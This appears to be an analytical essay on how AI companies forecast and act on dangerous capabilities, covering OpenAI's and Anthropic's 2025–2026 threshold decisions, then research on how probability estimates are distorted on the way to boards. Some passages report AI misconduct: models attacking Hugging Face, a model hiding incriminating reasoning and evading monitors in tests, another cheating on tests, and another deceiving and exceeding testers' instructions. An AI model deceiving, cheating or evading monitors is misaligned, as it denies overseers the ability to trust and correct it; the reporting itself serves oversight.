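OpenAI issued a similar warning on 25 February 2025 in the system card for deep research, its research tool. It wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to reach that point soon. In June it repeated the warning in a longer post that also listed preparations. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High biological capability. The company said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice create a biological threat.

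On 10 December 2025, OpenAI warned that some upcoming models might reach a High level of hacking risk. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was planning on the assumption that new models could pose that level of risk. OpenAI's models had improved from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking challenges between August and November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

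A week later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, the next in its Codex line of coding models, and placed it below High. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence. OpenAI extended the safeguards to GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, in March, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

| Warning | When | First model treated as High | Notice |
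| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | February 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Nearly five months |
| Cybersecurity | December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Eight weeks |

Both warnings came true, but they were easy forecasts to get right. OpenAI gave no probability or date, and it also later decided whether the models counted as High. Under a precautionary rule, staff who already expect a model to reach a threshold may find it harder to rule out that it has. OpenAI did not estimate in either warning when the models would reach Critical.

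The hacking scores couldn't have provided a forecast. They had risen 49 percentage points in three months, and at that rate the models would have reached 100% by early January. After that, the test could not have measured further progress. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired those challenges because its models had maxed them out.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, because it feared the model's hacking ability. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the first AI company to do this with a new model, and that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners.

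Anthropic decided on the restriction after testing a finished model. It wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the restriction. A formal trigger would therefore not have led to it, and neither would a forecast based on the trend. In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. A forecaster who extended the trend in January would have expected this ability around November. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws.

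Anthropic released a safer version for general use in June. Its head of product for research, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The two months in between gave the chosen companies time to repair their software first, but anyone outside the group had to wait. Anthropic hasn't explained in detail how it chose the partners, or whether anyone inside the company had predicted the jump.

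### GPT-6 Astra

One of the two causes of OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 was an attack by its own models on Hugging Face in July, rather than a forecast or a test. The company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. The pause affected some of Astra's training, although Astra had no part in the attack. According to Axios, an OpenAI engineer said at a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

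That same week, after a few days of evaluations showed a large improvement in Astra's coding and hacking, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical. It announced this the next day. Axios received the news first, and a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI also said it would ask government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test the model.

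Eleven days later, many of Astra's workloads were still on hold because they did not yet meet the new security rules, but some training and testing continued. OpenAI had begun monitoring every use of Astra with tools, and its monitors could alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging something. OpenAI expected staff to pause the work if they couldn't show within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. On 28 August it restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had held back.

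**The evidence for Critical.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The score is less informative than it looks because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it remembered.

OpenAI therefore relied on newer flaws and on tests that its own experts supervised, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, a goal and some standard tools, but no ideas for the attack. After 29 hours, the model had an attack that worked on a version without some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

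The outside testing company Irregular found a similar improvement but a lower limit on what Astra could do. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest practical challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model. It solved none of the seven in the most difficult group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI chose the higher classification, although a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued from Irregular's results that Astra fell short.

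For a model at Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in the same document that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra got there first. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was still promising a revision on 18 August, and most of the existing text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

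On a strict reading, the instruction required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra once it reached Critical, and to resume only after setting a Critical standard to compare the safeguards against. OpenAI did not follow the instruction on that reading, because some training and testing continued throughout August.

On a looser reading of the word "specified", OpenAI only had to decide what the safeguards should be. By 7 August it had a list that included isolated test environments, tighter network access, encryption of the model and universal monitoring, and it then stopped whatever did not comply. OpenAI could also argue that the instruction did not apply until it confirmed the Critical level. It announced that on 1 September, together with its judgement that the safeguards were good enough, so the halt would have begun and ended at the same time.

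OpenAI's actions fit the looser reading, but it never argued for that reading in public. In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, it did not mention the instruction to halt and relied instead on a more general rule in the framework, that safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm during development. That rule makes sense for a company that has to keep testing a model to secure it. But it also lets the same executives decide what is sufficient while the work continues, which an instruction to halt is largely meant to prevent.

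On 1 September OpenAI declined to say when it would release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI released the model two days later. Its Safety Advisory Group had made a recommendation based on an internal Safeguards Report, and the company's leadership then decided that the protections were good enough.

The limits mostly control who can use Astra's hacking ability. The version for ordinary users completed only 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92% for vetted users of a programme called Daybreak Blue. Both groups use the same model, so the restriction depends on identity checks, refusals and monitoring. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests covered the model alone, without the filters OpenAI added.

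OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor in one respect, because it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. It sometimes evaded the company's monitors when instructed to in tests. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it had behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary use.

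The evidence on ordinary use included something close to a forecast. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra in place of GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted how often each model seriously misbehaved. Astra was flagged about half as often. Anyone with access to the logs can repeat the test, and the company can compare the prediction with what Astra does after launch. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

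Helen Toner, the former director, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from inside a company.

OpenAI has kept much of the decision private. It has reasonably withheld parts of the Safeguards Report that could help attackers. In its posts about Astra, it also gave no probability of severe harm after safeguards, and did not say when the board's Safety and Security Committee learned of the finding or what the committee saw. It mentioned no earlier forecast there of when a model would reach Critical in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated another unreleased model because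 that model had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI hasn't named the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It also went beyond testers' instructions without checking with them first.

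Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. That may partly explain the cancellation, since a model that works alone for longer has more opportunities to exceed its instructions.

The recent trend would have been a poor guide to how GPT-6.1 Astra would behave. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model. In one set of tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to cheat 56% of the time, while Astra had never tried. A forecaster who extended that improvement would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to behave at least as well. Capability tends to rise from one model to the next, but honesty can get worse after a change in training, so it is much harder for a forecast to replace a test of the nearly finished model's honesty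 than a test of its capability.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company hasn't disclosed what score GPT-6.1 Astra needed for release, whether it set that score before the tests, or who made the final decision. The answers would help a board judge the process. If OpenAI set the standard in advance, the cancellation is good evidence that a trigger can stop a launch. If executives cancelled the launch because the results made them uneasy, OpenAI could still release the next model with similar results.

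### Forecasts, late tests and the cases nobody hears about

| Case | What prompted the decision | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Forecast of racing, effect unclear | Launch without a further six-month delay |
| Claude Opus 4 | Forecast, then inconclusive tests | Launch with stricter protections |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex | Forecasts, then inconclusive tests | Launch with High safeguards |
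| Claude Mythos Preview | Late tests | Access for selected companies only |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tests of the unfinished model, and a security incident | Partial pause, then limited release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late tests | Cancellation |

The companies launched every model in the forecast rows, while the late tests led to restrictions, pauses and a cancellation. When a forecast works, engineers build the safeguard while the model is still in training, and the launch looks uneventful. A late test leaves executives with fewer options, all of which attract attention. The problems also differed, since the 2025 forecasts were about ability and GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour. For these reasons, the outcomes don't show that leaders take tests more seriously than forecasts.

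Astra belongs partly in both groups. The Critical finding came from a late test, but OpenAI could build on the cyber safeguards that followed its December 2025 warning. The company is trying to start earlier in biology. It has begun planning for the Critical threshold and brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity experts for two days to work out which abilities to watch. Astra did not reach the Critical level on any of the four current biology tests. On a test of predicting whether altered viruses will assemble properly, it scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and below the threshold of 0.600.

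All of these cases are subject to bias, because companies announce the decisions they want people to know about. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release makes a company look careful and advertises the model's power. The less flattering cases came out through other sources. The public heard about the India test from a former employee and a biographer, and about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper.

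Suppose a company's staff raise ten warnings in a year and its leaders act on four. The company announces three of those four, and a warning that the leaders ignored leaks to the press. An outsider sees four warnings and concludes that leaders acted on 75% of warnings, when the true figure is 40%. Selective disclosure also distorts outsiders' estimates of forecast accuracy. If someone at OpenAI privately predicted in 2025 that a model would reach High in self-improvement by the following summer, that forecast was wrong, since Astra did not reach that level, and the company had no reason to publish it.

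## How risk estimates change as they pass up an organisation

Directors see more of a company's warnings than the public does, but rarely as the forecasters wrote them. Each person who passes an estimate upward shortens and rewords it.

The January forecast for Heron 3, an invented model, gives an 80% probability that it will break into between 26 and 34 of 40 practice systems. If the company's threshold is 33 and the possible scores follow a bell curve centred on 30, the model has about a 17% chance of reaching the threshold. Building the safeguard early was worthwhile at any chance above 10%, so work should start. But the team leader's summary gives only the expected score of 30, without the range. The head of safety doesn't want to seem alarmist and writes that Heron 3 is unlikely to cross the threshold. The board paper then combines this with a dozen other findings into a single rating,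 "below High". None of these statements is false, but the directors never see the 17% chance that would justify spending $20 million on the safeguard.

### Words in place of numbers

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for such estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent's own figure was 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer startled the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds.

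Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that the lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, though they had all worked on the text and agreed to the wording. It was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered how many of the others rested on the same kind of agreement.

He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to fix the meaning of the main phrases.

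| Phrase | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The 17% for Heron 3 falls into a gap between the last two rows. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that the table gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the analysts wrote. Kent conceded the second point and gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary.

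The best-known misunderstanding of this kind came ten years after the Yugoslavia estimate. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officers, evaluated a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Their memorandum, which listed 17 conclusions, called the arrangements for supplying the exiles "marginal at best" and warned that the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. The Chiefs ended by giving the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success".

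The officer who wrote in the report that the invasion plan had a "fair chance" later explained that he had meant "fair" as a warning, like a grade of C, and that the Joint Chiefs had put the odds of success at about three in ten. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) recounts that the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, remembered reading it as a warning. The head of the Marine Corps, David Shoup, thought the plan should have worked. Supporters of the invasion, which failed at the Bay of Pigs that April, had quoted the phrase in their briefings, and President Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the plan.

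The officer gave the figure of three in ten some fifteen years later, when he knew how the invasion had ended. The phrase wasn't the only source of confusion either. Just before it, the chiefs had described their view of the initial landing as "favorable". McNamara understood that the plan would probably fail but still thought it was the best opportunity the United States would get. A number would therefore probably not have changed his mind, though it might have changed Kennedy's.

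**How readers interpret probability words.** Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran an experiment with 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. Everyone read eight sentences from American intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each, they gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the words alone, with a link to the official definitions, with a definition that appeared when they hovered over them, or with the official range in brackets afterwards.

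The researchers then took the overlap between each reader's range and the official range and divided it by the total span of the two. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the overlap was 10 percentage points out of 19, or 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Words alone | 32% |
| Link to a table | 39% |
| Definition under the mouse pointer | 40% |
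| Range in brackets | 66% |

A glossary at the back of a board paper would probably do little good, because only about half the readers who had a link or a pop-up definition used it even once. Readers also disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely", which is a problem for safety teams because many of their warnings concern events that probably won't happen.

These readers were not executives, but Kent's colleagues were experienced professionals and disagreed just as much. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*) found that numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended meaning better than words alone.

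Writers may choose vague words over numbers when they want to sway the reader. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) paired 500 senders with 500 receivers. Each sender knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and could describe it to the receiver with a number or with a phrase such as "it is probable". When senders were paid for the receiver's accuracy, 14% preferred words. When they were paid to push the receiver's guess up or down, that share rose by 25 percentage points. In a second experiment, academics described research results to government policymakers. A reward for making the effect look large raised the share who preferred words by 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 13%.

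Thaler and his co-authors think this happens because people dislike lying. A sender who knows the chance is 57% would feel dishonest writing "66%", but less dishonest writing "probable". An executive who wants to launch Heron 3 could similarly write "unlikely" whether the forecasters had put its chance of crossing the threshold at 17% or 40%.

### Lost ranges

People often pass on a forecast without mentioning how reliable it is. In experiments reported in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025), participants listened to economic forecasts and passed them on by voice message. Other participants heard either the original or the retold version and then stated their own beliefs. *Lost in Transmission* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the retelling lost more than twice as much information about a forecast's reliability as about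 its level. Listeners who heard the retold versions gave reliable and unreliable forecasts similar weight.

Graeber and colleagues found that reliability came to mind less often for the people retelling the forecasts, although they did not consider it unimportant or hard to convey. If the same is true in companies, an easy remedy is a form with a blank space for the range, or a director who always asks for it.

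Leaving out an estimate's range matters most when the estimate is close to a threshold. A director who hears only METR's best estimate for the early Claude Mythos Preview, 17.4 hours, will think the model is comfortably below a 40-hour threshold, although METR's range extended to 55 hours.

However, writers can use some ranges to mislead. Thaler's team also let some senders choose between a single number and a ten-point interval. Paying them to persuade raised the use of intervals by 30 percentage points. If the true chance is 57%, "between 55 and 65%" is accurate but still draws the reader's guess upward. According to the CIA's *Review War and Chance*, Friedman wants analysts to write "75 percent" instead of "70 to 85 percent", and thinks some official lists of probability words encourage vagueness. A good report on Heron 3 would give a single figure for the chance of crossing the threshold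 and a range for the test score, because the score could vary that much.

### Softened bad news

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

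The gap was nearly as large for the main engines alone. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, while the managers they reported to said 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the company that built the engines were less cautious than those at Marshall and said 1 in 10,000.

Feynman offered two explanations for why managers' estimate of the risk was so much lower than engineers'. Managers may have wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the Shuttle, or they may have sincerely believed their figure, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. He didn't establish which was true. The official figure is also in some doubt, since a later director of Shuttle operations told the Los Angeles Times that NASA's estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000, which is still a hundred times lower than the engineers'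 estimate.

Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The managers' estimate implied a chance of about 1 in 4,000 of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights, and the engineers' estimate implied about 22%. The accident is therefore strong evidence against the managers' estimate, but even the engineers' was probably too low. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the early risk and found that it had barely fallen over the first 25 flights. The study put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, according to a newspaper report quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). Even if managers had passed on the engineers' figure unchanged, NASA's leaders would have received an estimate about ten times too low.

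Studies of other workplaces suggest why staff hold back bad news. In *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work*, 41% of the managers surveyed were often silent about problems, most commonly out of fear, followed by resignation. *Patterns and Potential Relationships of Organizational Silence Types Among Clinical Nurses* describes emergency nurses who left out unfavourable information when reporting to leaders because they feared being misunderstood. Senior people can make this worse by ignoring suggestions or treating dissent as disloyalty, according to a review of earlier research in *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention*. All this evidence is self-reported, and none of it measures how much employees would change a probability when reporting it.

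Modest reductions can add up to a large one. If three people in turn each reduce the 17% estimate for Heron 3 by a third, it falls to 11%, then 8%, then 5%. The second reduction takes it below 10%, the level at which the safeguard is worth building, although each person could defend their change as a matter of judgement.

Estimates can also rise as people pass them on. In *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, participants translated probabilities from words to numbers or from numbers to words, and the probabilities tended to grow along the chain. A conference poster by Salmen (2021) reports that low probabilities drifted towards the middle when people retold them, while high ones hardly moved. Unlike people working towards a product launch, these participants had no incentive to play down risks. Because estimates can move in either direction, a director can't correct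 for softening by, say, doubling every figure, and needs to see the forecasters' original number.

### Many findings in one rating

Compressing a dozen findings into one rating loses detail, but a more detailed rating may not help if the people who choose the rating have slightly different goals from the people who read it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this with a mathematical model in 1982.

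Suppose the safety team knows the probability *p* that Heron 3 will cross the threshold. The board knows only that *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The team sends the board a message, and the board chooses a level of preparation *y*, also between 0 and 1. The board wants *y* to equal *p*, and the team wants a somewhat stronger response, *p* + *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants:

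Board's loss = (y − p)²

Team's loss = (y − p − b)²

Suppose a team wants the board to respond as if a risk were 0.05 higher than it is. If the board took the team's figures at face value, a team that knew the risk was 0.30 would report 0.35. A board that realised this would subtract 0.05, so the team would report 0.40, and so on, which means the board can't rely on any exact figure.

Broad categories can still be credible, because moving up a whole category would produce a stronger response than even the team wants. When the board hears a category, it prepares for the midpoint. If *p* falls exactly on the line between two categories, the team must have no preference between them, so the response it wants must be halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each category is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest category has width *w*, then *N* categories fill the scale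 when

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The width *w* has to be more than zero, so *N* categories are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With *b* at 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the team can credibly communicate at most three. The lowest category is about 0.13 wide, and the other two are about 0.33 and 0.53 wide.

| Category | True probability | What the board prepares for |
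| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Top | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A disagreement of only five percentage points leaves the board unable to distinguish a 50% chance from a 95% chance. If *b* were 0.01, seven categories would be possible. If it were 0.25 or more, the board would learn nothing. (These are maximums, and the two sides can always end up with fewer.)

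The widest category is at the top because this team wants a stronger response. If the sender is an executive who wants a weaker one, the scale is reversed, with cutoffs at about 0.53 and 0.87, so "low" covers everything from no chance to slightly more than an even chance.

The model assumes a single exchange in which the team knows *p* exactly, the board knows *b*, and exaggeration carries no penalty because nobody can check. Real people are more honest than the model assumes. When Thaler and his co-authors paid senders to push receivers' guesses upward, about three-quarters of the numbers the senders chose were at most three points too high. But receivers were also more trusting, and didn't adjust enough even when they knew what the sender would gain. A real board may therefore get more detail than the model predicts and also believe more of the exaggeration.

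The limit on categories disappears if the board can inspect the evidence. A team that knows *p* is 0.95 will show its evidence. A team at 0.90 then has to do the same, or the board will assume a lower figure, and the same reasoning applies down the scale. Transluce's unredacted report to OpenAI's board committee allows some checking, although it covers tests of models, not forecasts.

A scored record of past forecasts also helps, because a team that exaggerates today will find it harder to persuade the board next year. But small exaggerations take a long time to detect. For forecasts near 50%, the board would need about 400 outcomes to distinguish an exaggeration of five percentage points from bad luck with reasonable confidence, while an exaggeration of 20 points would take about 25.

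### What High and Critical leave out

A safety committee that hears a model is rated High knows that some action is required. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that probability words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the opposite. Levels such as High and Critical probably work like the words in that respect, although they don't come from the kind of bargaining that Crawford and Sobel described.

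A model's level is little guide to how close it is to the next level. Astra scored 0.528 on OpenAI's virus test, where the threshold is 0.600, and a score of 0.599 would have given the same result. The level also doesn't show what kind of evidence it is based on. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology only as a precaution, but a model that had plainly demonstrated the ability could have received the same rating.

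Giving a board only the current model's rating is a serious problem when safeguards take months to build. Suppose the forecast probability that the next Heron model will cross the High threshold is 4% in January, 12% in April and 30% in July. The model already on sale is rated "below High" throughout, so the board gets no warning, although the safeguards have been worth building since April.

More levels would make the rating more informative only if the board could check it. If the executives who want to launch also choose the level, and nobody else sees the evidence, they can understate the risk as easily on a ten-level scale as on a three-level one.

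### A report that fits on one page

Executives can reasonably object that part-time directors need simple reports, and that some readers handle numbers badly. In the experiment with the intelligence reports, less numerate readers' interpretations were further from the official meanings.

Numbers can also confuse experienced leaders. In 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their answers ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%. According to Friedman, Obama said the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion".

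But the choice is not between a single rating and a hundred-page appendix. The main points about Heron 3 fit easily on one page:

| | Heron 3, February |
| --- | --- |
| Current rating | Heron 2 is below High |
| Forecast | 17% chance (unlikely) that Heron 3 reaches the threshold of 33 in October |
| Expected score | 30 out of 40, with an 80% range of 26 to 34 |
| Decision | Whether to start the $20 million safeguard now; worthwhile above 10% |
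| Main dissent | The head of testing puts the chance at 40%, because better tools would have raised Heron 2's score from 12 to 20 |

Putting the number before the word is better because the order affects how readers interpret an estimate. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which "unlikely (20% chance)" led readers to think of outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. When the wording was "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one.

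The forecasters say 17% and the head of testing says 40%, but the board doesn't have to decide who is right, because both estimates are above the 10% threshold for starting work. If the head of testing had said 4%, the decision would depend on who was right, and the directors would know whom to question.

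## Why leaders trust one forecaster and not another

Directors have usually made a rough guess before they read that Heron 3 has a 17% chance of crossing its threshold. How far they move from that guess depends partly on who made the forecast. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly by paying volunteers small amounts to estimate quantities.

### How far people move towards advice

In the standard experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's and can then revise. Researchers measure the influence of the advice as

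Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight is 0 if the participant ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely. If the director first guesses 5%, reads the forecasters' 17% and settles on 9%, the weight is (9 − 5) ÷ (17 − 5), or about 0.33.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The true average may be somewhat lower, because studies that found little influence seem less likely to have been published. People moved further toward the advice when the researchers described the adviser as an expert or gave another sign of quality. The table applies the averages to a director whose initial estimate is 5%.

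| How the director sees the forecasters | Average weight | Director's revised estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low quality | 0.32 | 8.8% |
| No particular view | 0.37 | 9.4% |
| High quality | 0.48 | 10.8% |

The safeguard for Heron 3 is worth building if the chance of needing it is above 10%. The director will start work only if the forecasters look like experts, because the same forecast from anyone else wouldn't convince the director that the chance is that high.

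If the errors of the director and the forecasters are independent, the most accurate weight is

Best weight = D² ÷ (D² + F²)

where D is the typical size of the director's error and F is the typical size of the forecasters'. With equally good estimates the best weight is 0.5, and a director who gives 0.39 instead loses very little, since the typical error grows by only about 2%. But if the director's errors are usually twice as large, the best weight is 0.8. A director who gives such forecasters 0.48, the average for advisers who look like experts, ends up with a typical error 28% larger than necessary. Discounting advice is therefore most costly when the adviser is much better informed, as an AI company's forecasters usually are compared with its part-time directors.

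Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, also found that people adjust how much they rely on different advisers but still give too much weight to their own judgement. In their experiment, 89 people judged which way dots were moving on a screen, with advice from seven computer advisers that differed in accuracy and confidence. Participants relied too much on themselves even when the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were, and they missed out on the most accuracy with the better advisers.

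People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's, according to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*. They may also stay too close to the first number they thought of. If not knowing the adviser's reasons matters more, a forecaster who explains how she reached 17% should have more influence than one who only states the number.

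Citing earlier research, Zonca and colleagues note that people also give too much weight to opinions that confirm what they already believe. The standard measure of how much people use advice can't capture this when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. A director who guesses 5% and then hears 5% keeps the same estimate but may become much more confident in it.

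### Formulas and people

Some capability forecasts come mainly from a formula, such as METR's trend in task length. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, use "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, which would include METR's trend. In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, a second saw how a statistical model did on 15 students, a third saw both their own results and the model's, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

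In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was more accurate than the people. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it beat them. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* discusses the possible explanation that people expect algorithms to be perfect and so treat an ordinary error as proof that the whole method is broken.

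Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019) found that people preferred advice from algorithms. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. Participants who thought an algorithm had produced the advice gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. The pattern held when participants forecast song rankings and romantic attraction. Academic researchers who tried to predict the attraction result expected the opposite.

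The two findings are mostly compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Participants in Dietvorst's studies who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. Trust in an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over a stranger's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

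Studies still partly conflict on whether people trust algorithms less than human forecasters. In the experiment reported in *Blame the Machine?*, 130 business students discounted a stock forecast more steeply when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The kind of task may explain part of the conflict. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that people preferred AI to humans only when they thought it was more capable and saw no need to tailor the answer to an individual. Predicting product sales is a typical example, according to MIT Sloan. A chief executive who believes that the company's next model is a special case may well want a person to forecast its capabilities.

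Visible errors are a problem for forecasters who keep honest records. Anyone who publishes 80% ranges for long enough will have public misses. An expert who gives opinions in meetings may have been wrong just as often without anyone counting.

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). A company could let its safety committee move the 17% up or down by a few points. This might make the forecast worse. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites evidence that people adjust forecasts out of optimism or to make them feel like their own. But a small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if the committee would otherwise ignore the forecast, provided that someone records both the original and the adjusted numbers.

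Professional experience doesn't seem to make people more open to advice. Logg and colleagues gave 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals the same questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The professionals heavily discounted advice from both people and algorithms, typically giving it a weight below 0.3. When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The accuracy comparison covers only three events, so I wouldn't rely on it much, but the discounting is worrying. At a weight of 0.3, the director who started at 5% would move only to 8.6%, and nobody would start work on the safeguard.

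### Whether admitting uncertainty costs credibility

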